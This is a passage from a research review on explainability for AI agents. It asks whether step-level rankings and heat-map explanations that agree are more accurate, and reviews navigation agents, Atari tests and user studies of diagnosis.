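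Keeping more than one part reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues tested the likelihood gain on their auditing benchmark, using three small language models in place of the agent's own. The correct source ranked first in 0.1 to 25.9 per cent of cases and in the top five in 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. A second stage that searched all five would still have missed the source in more than a third of cases. The test put the method at a disadvantage because it did not receive the auditor's question, but an engineer without access to the agent's own model would also need a substitute.

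Liu and colleagues' own system also chooses the source of an action first, then looks for intermediate evidence only between the source and the action. In one run, a customer-service agent changed a user's address. The new postcode first appeared at step 12, when the agent looked up an old order, and the agent used it at step 17 for a different order before making the change at step 18. Step 17 was the correct intermediate evidence, but the system chose it as the source. No steps lay between 17 and 18, so the system returned no intermediate evidence.

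In the reported figures for failures that spread from one step to later ones, the evidence was much better when the system chose the right source. With the right source, the evidence scored 98.7 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The system chose the right source in 41.6 per cent of all such failures, and the average F1 across all of them was 67.3 per cent, which implies a score of about 45 per cent when it chose the wrong source.

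Keeping more candidate steps in the first stage helped with questions about where a value such as the postcode came from. The system normally accepts a source without further checks if its three small models agree on it. Sending every case to a separate model, which chose from each small model's top three candidates, raised accuracy from 36.5 to 45.1 per cent. Using the top five raised it to 51.5 per cent. This added less than a second per question, so keeping several candidate steps seems better than keeping only one.

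### Evidence spread over several steps

A ranking of single steps can also miss evidence that works only in combination. Suppose an agent makes a payment only if it has an account number, which arrives at step 2, and an approval, which arrives at step 6. The probability of payment is 0.01 until both are present and 0.9 afterwards. The likelihood gain is 0 for step 2 and $\log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$ for step 6, so the second stage would never cover the account number. Leave-one-out would give both steps a score of 4.5.

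Leave-one-out, by contrast, can miss repeated evidence. If the approval appears in messages at steps 6 and 7, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0, while the likelihood gain credits step 6.

In Chen and colleagues' results on attacks that develop over several steps, neither the likelihood gain nor leave-one-out was consistently better at finding the labelled preparatory steps. In 30 runs from one source, the gain put none of these steps in its top three, while leave-one-out recovered 23 per cent. In 85 runs from another source, the gain recovered 47 per cent and leave-one-out 21 per cent.

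The problem also arises outside language models. *TimeSliver* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, notes that the useful information is often spread over many time steps. In Ismail and colleagues' "rare feature" data, for example, a few features carry the signal in most of the steps. Choosing the top steps hardly narrows the search there, so it would make more sense to look for the features first.

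### A different instrument at each level

*T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) divides explanation into three levels for data that combine images and tables over time. One of its two datasets comes from fertility treatment, where each visit produces an ultrasound image and clinical measurements such as hormone levels. The method first gives each visit a Shapley value. Within the most influential visits, it compares the image with the measurements by how much attention the network gives each. It then draws a Grad-CAM map of the image and applies integrated gradients to the measurements. The three levels together take less than a second.

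The model being explained is not very accurate. Its AUC for predicting whether an embryo transfer succeeds was 0.660, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the other dataset, it accounted for about 26.5 per cent of the variation in wheat yields. An explanation of a weak model can still be accurate, but readers learn more from it about the model than about fertility or wheat.

Inha and colleagues tested the first level by removing the three visits with the highest Shapley values, which lowered the AUC by 0.042, compared with 0.027 for three random visits. Patients had two to eight visits, so removing three would leave some with no data in either case, which makes the difference harder to detect. The gap was much larger for wheat, where removing the top three time points raised the prediction error by 0.112, compared with 0.018 for random ones. Neither test covers the second or third level.

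Scores from the three levels can't be combined into one account because they measure different things. A Shapley value is a change in the prediction and can be negative. Attention weights are never negative and don't show whether the image raised or lowered the prediction. *TIMING* (2025) draws the same distinction between signed methods, which show the direction of an effect, and unsigned ones, which show only its size. Training also included a term that favored spread-out attention, so an even split between image and measurements may partly reflect that term.

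The difference in signs could make the levels contradict each other within a single visit. If a visit lowered the predicted chance of success, a Grad-CAM map drawn for success would still highlight only the evidence for success, because Grad-CAM discards negative contributions. A doctor who moved from the first level to the third would learn that the visit counted against success and then be shown only the evidence in favour of it.

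The evidence can be puzzling even when the score is positive. In one correct prediction of success, the Grad-CAM map highlighted regions outside the main anatomical structures. Inha and colleagues suggest that the model may have used context or flaws in the image. The map could also be wrong, and the first-level test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Two meanings of an important step

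The methods above rank steps by their influence on a prediction or an action. An engineer who starts with the critical steps searches for evidence differently. For the delivery robot, this search excludes the fork, so the sign no longer distracts from the light at the door. But the engineer still has no cue to find on the bridge.

If the robot remembers the light from two steps earlier, finding the step first makes the evidence harder to find, because the search then covers only the picture at the door. The likelihood gain could find the earlier step, because it ranks steps by when the information arrived, not by when the robot had to use it. An engineer who starts from a critical step therefore also needs to search backwards through what the agent had observed by then.

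The methods in Ismail and colleagues' study did worst at finding the right feature within the right step, and that task remains for NavGPT after the search is restricted to step 5.

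## Does agreement show that the explanations are accurate?

Suppose the engineer who narrowed the search to step 5 draws a heat map, and it highlights the staircase. The step and the evidence now fit together, so most people would trust both explanations more. Supporters of the different views would disagree about whether they should. Wang and colleagues treat contradictory explanations as a defect, which suggests that agreement is a good sign. But if the two levels address different questions, accurate explanations should differ at places like the fork, and agreement there would be a reason for suspicion.

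*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more often about which features matter. The paper accepts that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, but argues that it can act as a sanity check and makes the choice of method matter less. The choice would matter less even if all the methods were wrong in the same way.

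Disagreement doesn't reliably identify a bad explanation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared several explanations of ChatGPT's answers, including some that ChatGPT wrote itself. Every pair of methods disagreed strongly, although all the methods scored about equally on tests of faithfulness. Earlier work on classifiers had found strong disagreement between methods with very different scores. The ChatGPT result may have occurred because all the explanations were mediocre and a much better one was missing.

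### Shared mistakes

Agreement between two methods is good evidence that their explanations are accurate when the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose a journey has six steps, and each method finds the right one 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. They agree on the right step with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.032. When they agree, they are right about 92 per cent of the time (0.36/0.392). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time but are still right only 60 per cent of the time.

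Agreement that comes from a constraint, as in C2FA, can't provide evidence that the explanations are accurate. Agreement in DEFT can provide some evidence, because training on random moves gives its Mask Head some independence. But both explanations rely on surrogates, so if the surrogates misrepresent a scene, the explanations could agree and both be wrong.

### How closely the surrogates imitate the agents

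Wang and colleagues checked the surrogates by comparing paths. They first measured how similar an agent's repeated runs were to each other, because the agents are unstable, and then how similar the surrogates' paths were to the agent's. Their main measure was nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping), which is also used in DEFT's reward. It is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they diverge. A second score, CLS, measures how much of one path the other covers, in any order, and penalises paths of the wrong length.

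| Agent | nDTW, agent with itself | nDTW, surrogates with agent | CLS, agent with itself | CLS, surrogates with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MapGPT | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| NavGPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

For NavGPT, 0.55 is close to 0.60, but 0.60 is a low standard because the agent often takes a different route when it repeats a journey. On nDTW, MapGPT's surrogates match the agent slightly better than the agent's own runs match each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrogates capture the agent's central tendency. This is plausible, since a surrogate that keeps to the usual route can be closer to each run than the runs are to each other. But such a surrogate leaves out the detours, some of which may be the mistakes that need explaining.

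NavGPT-2 gives the clearest test because its runs barely vary, and the surrogates match its paths much less closely than its own runs match each other. The negative logarithm of an nDTW score roughly measures this gap. A score of 0.80 corresponds to an average mismatch of about 0.22 times the distance threshold (−ln 0.80), compared with 0.01 for the agent's own runs.

Similar paths don't show that the surrogates' decisions have the same basis as the agent's. An agent and a surrogate could leave a room by the same door, one because of a sofa and the other because of a rug. The surrogates are also trained on more than the agent's behaviour. They learn from a demonstrator that chooses corrective moves using the shortest path. At NavGPT's staircase, imitating the agent would favour going down, while the demonstrator would favour going up. The surrogates may therefore resemble the agent least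 when it fails, and the published similarities don't separate failed journeys from successful ones.

### Good and bad maps from poor imitators

Wang and colleagues also describe four journeys on which the surrogates took quite different paths from the agent. The table includes insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better).

| Agent | What the heat maps highlighted | nDTW | CLS | Insertion | Deletion |
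|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | An arch, a long table, a fireplace | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| NavGPT | Vases, wall decorations, stairs | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| NavGPT-2 | Stairs, a stone statue, steps leading down | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| NavGPT-2 | A door, windows, the exit door | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The heat maps failed on the second journey. The directions mentioned a walkway, but the maps highlighted vases, wall decorations and stairs. The agent usually kept its choice when the highlighted pixels were removed and usually changed it when only those pixels were left. Wang and colleagues conclude that the maps may show the surrogates' own biases instead of the agent's reasoning. If the Mask Head had also ranked the steps with the stairs as critical, the two explanations would have agreed on the wrong evidence.

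The other three maps were good even though the surrogates imitated the agents poorly, so path similarity is an unreliable guide to map quality. The failed journey ranked last on nDTW, but on CLS it ranked above two of the journeys with good maps.

The insertion and deletion scores add up to 1 in all four cases. Scores from two separate tests need not do this, and for each of the three agents, the average scores add up to between 1.39 and 1.53. If Wang and colleagues calculated one score from the other in these cases, each journey provides one piece of evidence instead of two. The scores for the failed journey are also consistent with two and five choices out of seven, so a single choice could change them substantially.

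NavGPT adds a difficulty because it works from text and never receives the pixels that its heat map colours. A pixel can influence its choice only by changing the output of the captioning model or the object detector. Blurring a staircase might leave the word "staircase" in the description, or it might remove a railing from the description of the next view. A good insertion score shows that the highlighted regions were enough to produce descriptions that led to the same choice, but not which words GPT-4 relied on. If GPT-4 misread a correct description of the stairs, the mistake happened after the image had been turned into text.

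### Changing the game to test a heat map

Researchers who study game-playing agents can test a heat map more directly by altering the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found that only 3 of the 46 claims in their survey came with any further experimental evidence, so they tested three hypotheses of their own:

- In Breakout, heat maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the heat didn't reliably follow the tunnel.
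- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent in the heat maps as the player. The researchers tried fixing the score, counting it down, setting it to random values and resetting it at intervals. These changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but had little effect on the heat. Changes in heat and changes in reward had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27.
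- Enemies in Amidar seemed to attract more heat when they were close to the player. Neither measurements from ordinary play nor moving the enemies supported this.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that heat maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish them. Their results are stronger evidence against the interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. If an agent responds to a tunnel in one place but ignores the same tunnel elsewhere, an accurate map should change too. In Amidar, the maps correctly indicated that the agent used the score, but didn't show how much a false score would harm its performance.

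Later tests have had mixed results. Huber and colleagues compared five types of heat map on four Atari games, and none did well on every measure. The method that best explained the state value was usually not the best at explaining the choice of action. When the test replaced hidden pixels with random noise, random maps initially beat every method at finding what mattered for the action in two of the games. Changing what the methods themselves used to replace pixels improved two of them on this test, but both then did little better than random maps when the test replaced hidden pixels with black ones.

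They also randomised each agent's network layer by layer, which should change an accurate map considerably. Randomising the output layer, which produces the action scores, barely changed the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. Measuring only the chosen action's score, instead of all the scores together, largely fixed this. A map that hardly depends on the output layer could match a ranking of steps simply because both pick out moving objects.

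A coherent account can still mislead, as a Pong experiment in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows. Heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. They would have agreed with a ranking that marked the frames with the approaching ball as critical, and a reader of both could have concluded that the agent watched the ball and returned it. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The agents had learned to follow that paddle, whose vertical position correlated with the ball's at above 0.99. Another agent, trained without the opponent's position, could play both versions, so the altered game was still playable. The heat maps had highlighted the opponent's paddle but did not show that the agents depended on it.

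The best evidence in favour of heat maps comes from Breakout. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the heat on each object for agents trained with four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60 per cent of the heat on the bricks, while A2C and PPO agents had about 20 per cent. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward during parts of training, but A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

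Three other heat-map methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. In this case, the methods agreed and the prediction about performance was correct. But Beylier and colleagues averaged the heat over 50 game states and measured the reward over whole games, so their results support a general claim about what an agent relies on but do not show whether a map is accurate at one critical step.

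### Stable attributions and failed runs

Agreement can also mean that a single method gives similar rankings when the input changes slightly. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured this stability on a static task, identifying which job postings were for IT jobs. The word rankings before and after small changes had a correlation of 0.86 for a simple statistical classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. A high correlation doesn't establish accuracy, since a method that gave every posting the same ranking would score 1.

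Chaduvula and colleagues contrast this stability with their finding that attributions failed to locate what went wrong in agent runs. They collected runs from an airline customer-service agent (50 tasks) and a web-browsing agent (33 tasks). GPT-5 then marked whether each run violated each of six criteria, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping consistent track of the situation. They gave it the log of actions, tool calls and observations, but no information about whether the run had succeeded.

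For the airline agent, GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the others. To compare these judgements with attributions, the researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. Agreement with the user's intent influenced the predictions most, followed by consistent tracking.

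These attributions explain a model of GPT-5's marks, not the agent's use of its inputs. The six marks contain no information about when anything happened, so no attribution method could have used them to find the step that went wrong. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a heat map or a ranking of words could explain the agent's decision at a particular step. GPT-5 identified the type of fault in each run, and Chaduvula and colleagues leave comparisons with human judges to future work. In the airline results, the percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the summary of the runs lists 28 and 22.

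### Why the usual tests don't settle the matter

Researchers usually test a ranking of steps against the reward and a heat map against the action. DEFT's evaluation uses both tests, and two explanations could each pass their own test and still contradict each other. For the delivery robot, a ranking that puts the bridge and the door first would pass the reward test, and a heat map that highlights the sign at the fork would pass the action test. The tests also average over different things. A heat map might be good at most steps and wrong at the critical one, and that error would barely affect its average score.

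Even two tests of the same heat map can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One test, sufficiency, measures how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted evidence remains, so a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far it falls when the highlighted evidence is removed, so a large fall is good.

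Suppose an agent approves a refund with probability 0.9 if it has both an order number and a receipt. If it lacks either one, it approves with probability 0.6 if it has a manager's note and 0.1 if it doesn't. The agent has the order number, the receipt and the note.

| Highlighted evidence | Fall with only this evidence (sufficiency) | Fall without this evidence (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
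| Manager's note | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Receipt | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The note does better on sufficiency and the receipt on comprehensiveness. In DEFT's results for NavGPT, the SMDL method similarly had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test needs a justification, which should come partly from what the explanation is for. An engineer repairing an agent, for example, needs to find the evidence that changed its action at a step where that action changed the result.

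### A joint test of action and return

One experiment could check for both:

1. Take a recorded run, the step that the ranking puts first, and the evidence that the heat map puts first at that step.
2. Return the agent to that step with the same history, and let it finish the run many times with nothing altered.
3. Repeat this with the highlighted evidence altered at that step.
4. Repeat it again with an equal amount of other evidence altered instead.
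5. Each time, record the action at that step and the return at the end.

If $s$ is the original situation, $s'$ the altered one, $a$ the original action and $G$ the return from that step on, the two results are

$$\Delta_{\text{action}} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s'), \qquad \Delta_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s'].$$

The matched test for telling apparent conflicts from real ones used only the return. Measuring the action as well separates cases that can't be told apart from the return alone.

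| Action changes | Return changes | Likely meaning | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The evidence guided a choice that mattered | The light at the door |
| Yes | No | The evidence guided a choice that made no difference | The sign at the fork |
| No | No | The evidence did not guide the choice | The railings on the bridge |
| No | Yes | The evidence affected a later choice | A light that the robot remembers until it reaches the door |

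Two more tests would help interpret the results. If neither the action nor the return changes, forcing a different action would show whether the step is critical anyway, as it is on the bridge. If both change, the researcher could alter the evidence but force the original action. If the return then recovers, the changed action caused the loss, rather than something the agent remembered.

For a failed run such as NavGPT's, the researcher should test for an improvement instead. They could edit the text at step 5 to state clearly which way the stairs lead. If GPT-4 then went up and reached its destination more often, that would support both the choice of step and the choice of evidence.

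The alteration has to be large enough to have a detectable effect, and Wang, Meng and colleagues also warn that scores from alterations of different sizes aren't comparable. Huber and colleagues' results suggest trying more than one kind of replacement. Unstable agents also need many runs. If altering the evidence cut the success rate from 60 to 30 per cent, with 20 runs of each version, the drop would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points and would be only just detectable.

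Researchers could find out whether agreement shows accuracy by sorting many pairs of explanations into those that agree and those that don't, then running the test on every pair. If the highlighted evidence affected both the action and the return in 60 per cent of the agreeing pairs and 30 per cent of the others, agreement would be a useful sign. If the rates were the same, agreement would not help an engineer judge accuracy.

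No published study appears to have done this. Atrey et al. and Beylier et al. altered evidence during whole games and measured the reward, but not the effect on the action at a critical step. Agrawal et al. came closer in their robot experiments, where they measured both the planned movement and the success of the task, but they used separate tests and didn't single out critical steps.

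## Do people diagnose agents better with matching explanations?

Matching explanations might help people diagnose an agent even if the match is weak evidence that either explanation is accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that they do help, because when explanations don't match, people have to work out for themselves how the timing of a mistake relates to the scene. If the two levels answer different questions, people should benefit from having both, and they may learn something from a mismatch.

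### DEFT's user study

Wang and colleagues tested DEFT on 20 people. A quarter were experts, half were students or practitioners with some knowledge of the field, and a quarter had no knowledge of it. After a tutorial, each person looked at eight journeys with explanations from DEFT and from a combination of the best separate methods, which were the value gap for the steps and SMDL for the heat maps.

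For four of the journeys, participants chose which explanation better matched their intuition and which better explained the agent's reasoning. They chose DEFT in 78 per cent of trials for matching their intuition and in 75 per cent for explaining the reasoning. The other four journeys were failures, including one on a staircase. Participants watched a replay and used the explanations to identify the cause, such as misreading the direction of the stairs or ignoring an instruction. Wang and colleagues report that participants found the exact cause in 64 per cent of trials with DEFT and 30 per cent with the separate methods.

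Participants complained that the separate methods' heat maps were often irrelevant or contradictory even at the right step, and found DEFT's more coherent and focused. In 6 per cent of trials neither explanation helped, mostly because DEFT's heat map was too diffuse in repetitive places, such as a corridor of identical doors.

The 64 and 30 per cent may be shares of the answers to one question rather than separate success rates. Together with the 6 per cent, they add up to 100 and fit 51, 24 and 5 of the 80 trials. Separate success rates would have no reason to add up to 100, because a person could find the cause with both explanations. Wang and colleagues also describe this part of the survey as asking which explanation was most helpful for finding the cause. If the figures are answers to that question, they show that people clearly preferred DEFT, but not that it doubled anyone's ability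 to diagnose failures.

Even if the figures are success rates, they may not reflect the effect of each explanation alone, because participants examined both explanations of the same failure and could have used what they learned from one to understand the other. Nobody watched the replays without an explanation, so we also don't know how many causes people would have found from the video alone.

### Why the study can't isolate agreement

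DEFT's explanations fit together better than those from the separate methods, but its heat maps had also scored slightly better than SMDL's on most accuracy tests. A heat map that highlights irrelevant regions is poor whichever step it accompanies. The participants' complaints could therefore be about the quality of the heat maps and have little to do with whether the explanations matched.

The rankings of steps differed too. But the heat maps in the separate package were for steps already selected by value gap, so its two explanations couldn't point to different steps. The study is therefore relevant only to whether the evidence fits the step.

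Researchers could separate these effects by mixing the packages, because DEFT's heat maps don't depend on its ranking of steps. One new group would get the value gap's steps with DEFT's heat maps, and another would get DEFT's steps with SMDL's heat maps. If the first new group did as well as people given all of DEFT, better heat maps would be enough to explain DEFT's advantage. If the pairing itself helped, all of DEFT would produce a larger improvement than the sum of those from its steps and heat maps separately.

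The question about intuition can also favor inaccurate explanations. A participant who knows that the stairs matter will probably find a heat map of the stairs intuitive. If the agent went the wrong way because of a lamp, an accurate heat map would highlight the lamp and seem less intuitive.

### Earlier studies of combined explanations

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) seem to have run the first user study to combine the two levels for reinforcement-learning agents, in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They showed 133 people recruited online short clips of three agents playing Pacman. One agent had learned from the ordinary score, one only from eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

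Each participant saw one of four kinds of video summary. The clips showed either random moments or important ones, where the best action was worth much more than the second best, and they came with or without a heat map laid over the video. No group saw heat maps alone, because any summary with heat maps still requires choosing which moments to show.

In one task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected the objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. In the other, they saw two agents at a time and chose which should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better player.

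| Summary | Score for selecting objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction in the first task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Without heat maps, showing important moments significantly improved performance on both tasks. Heat maps made no significant difference to either task. They may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (p = 0.062), but those people did worse at selecting objects. People who saw important moments wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies when they also had heat maps (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088).

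People seemed to learn different things from the two explanations. Heat maps helped them notice that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pacman, while important moments helped them identify the agents' goals. This somewhat supports the view that the two levels explain different things. But Huber and colleagues didn't vary how well the highlighted objects fitted the reason a moment was important, so their results provide little evidence on whether matching explanations help people diagnose agents.

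Many participants also had trouble with the heat maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the first task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread heat as a sign of a good agent, when it meant the agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the heat maps with bar charts. The bars divide an action's value among the kinds of reward the agent expects. For a car on a highway, these were rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. In symbols, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, where $c$ runs over the kinds of reward. In the highway study, a moment's importance was the value of the best action $a^{*}$ minus that of the worst action $a^{-}$, so it follows that

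$$Q(s,a^{*}) - Q(s,a^{-}) = \sum_c \big[Q_c(s,a^{*}) - Q_c(s,a^{-})\big].$$

The bars therefore account exactly for the gap that made the moment important. This is the consistency property, applied to kinds of reward instead of input features.

Participants judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized. After screening, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in a similar one with Pacman. The bars significantly improved participants' answers in both studies. Showing important moments helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. Overall, bars shown with important moments did no better than bars shown with random moments.

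Combining bars with important moments may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked these preferences correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars and important moments, and 44 per cent with bars and random moments. Without bars, they were correct 26 per cent of the time with important moments and 18 per cent with random moments. The confidence intervals for the two results with bars overlap, so the added benefit of showing important rather than random moments alongside bars is uncertain.

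So even when the two explanations fit exactly, people didn't necessarily gain much from having both. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars suited the task so well that the choice of moments hardly mattered. Their study also doesn't compare matching explanations with conflicting ones, because the bars fit the gap at random moments too.

The highway study gives a reason to be careful with DEFT's preference figures, because people shown bars gave better answers but weren't more confident or satisfied. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found something similar with 20 participants. A new kind of summary improved their answers about how agents coordinate, but they showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings.

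*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) also relies mainly on ratings. Its agent plays text adventures and gives both kinds of explanation. At each step it names the facts that most influenced its action, and afterwards it identifies the steps needed to reach the goal. People rated the two kinds about equally, except that the explanations given afterwards made it significantly easier to understand the actions in light of the goal. The study didn't ask anyone to diagnose a failure.

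### Debugging language-model agents

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for language-model agents that write software. The debugger shows a run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each event, and lets developers pause the run, open the full text of any message and edit it. Twelve people used either this tool or ordinary logs. The success rate for finding bugs was 60 per cent with the debugger and 17 per cent with logs, but scores for understanding a run were almost the same (67 per cent with the debugger and 64 per cent with logs).

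These rates are rough because so few people took part, and the debugger doesn't calculate which steps or inputs mattered. Still, the result suggests that developers may benefit a lot from moving easily between a step and its details and from testing a change. DEFT's advantage could likewise come partly from explanations that were easier to read together. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how much step-level and feature-level explanations agree while keeping their quality the same.

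### When a conflict is a useful warning

Agreement could also make people worse at diagnosis. If a wrong heat map happens to fit the critical step, the two explanations are convincing together, and an engineer may stop investigating where a conflict might have prompted a check.

Studies of language models' answers give this argument some support. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7 per cent when it wasn't, and about 73 per cent when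 there was none. The contradictions may therefore have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

Kim and colleagues found these contradictions, rather than creating them, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none for correct ones. Those three answers might have been easier to reject even without a contradiction, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a contradiction would make people reject correct answers too. That would be a serious problem for agents. At the delivery robot's fork, for example, an engineer who took the conflict as a warning would discard two accurate explanations.

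In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately showed people both sides. Participants judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
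|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, while the two-sided one helped them tell the two apart. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the gap between 58 and 47 per cent could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues' results are also only indirect evidence about step rankings and heat maps, because the study tested arguments about whether an answer is correct rather than explanations of what an agent did.

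People may react differently to conflicting explanations depending on who or what gives them. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) showed experts in learning science two explanations of a student's performance. When the explanations differed considerably, the experts' trust fell if the explanations came from two models, but not if the same ones came from two human teaching assistants. So disagreement seems to lower trust in models, but this is useful only if it leads people to reject wrong explanations more often than accurate ones.

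### A study that would decide it

To measure the effect of agreement, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the heat maps equally accurate. They could adapt the design of *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), which separated whether an explanation was faithful to a model from whether it aligned with what people already knew, and tested all four combinations on 22 students and 22 doctors. The students' trust was associated with faithfulness and the doctors' with alignment, which suggests that experts may be especially easy to persuade with a wrong explanation that looks sensible.

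Researchers could train two navigation agents that make the same wrong turn at the same staircase for different reasons. One misreads the stairs, and the other has learned to walk towards lamps. All participants would see the same replay and critical step, but each would see only one of two heat maps.

| Heat map | Agent that misreads the stairs | Agent that follows lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the stairs | Accurate and fits the step | Inaccurate but fits the step |
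| Highlights the lamp | Inaccurate and doesn't fit | Accurate but doesn't seem to fit |

Before the study, the researchers would alter the stairs and the lamp to confirm what each agent relies on. They would also choose scenes in which the two accurate heat maps have equal fidelity, as do the two inaccurate ones. Comparing the maps within each pair would then show the effect of agreement alone. Further groups with only the replay, only the step, or only heat maps would show whether people gain from having both explanations.

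Participants should see one package per failure and earn a bonus for correct answers. The researchers could ask them whether the agent would still go the wrong way without the lamp, rather than which explanation they prefer, and then run the agent to find out. Detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in correct answers would take about 170 answers per package. If each person sees eight failures, two with each package, the study would need about 85 people, and preferably more because answers from the same person aren't independent.

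Suppose that agreement raised correct diagnoses from 50 to 70 per cent when the heat map was accurate, but lowered them from 40 to 20 per cent when it was inaccurate. If a share $q$ of the heat maps were accurate, the overall gain in percentage points would be

$$20q - 20(1-q) = 40q - 20.$$

Matching explanations would then help people only if more than half of the heat maps were accurate.
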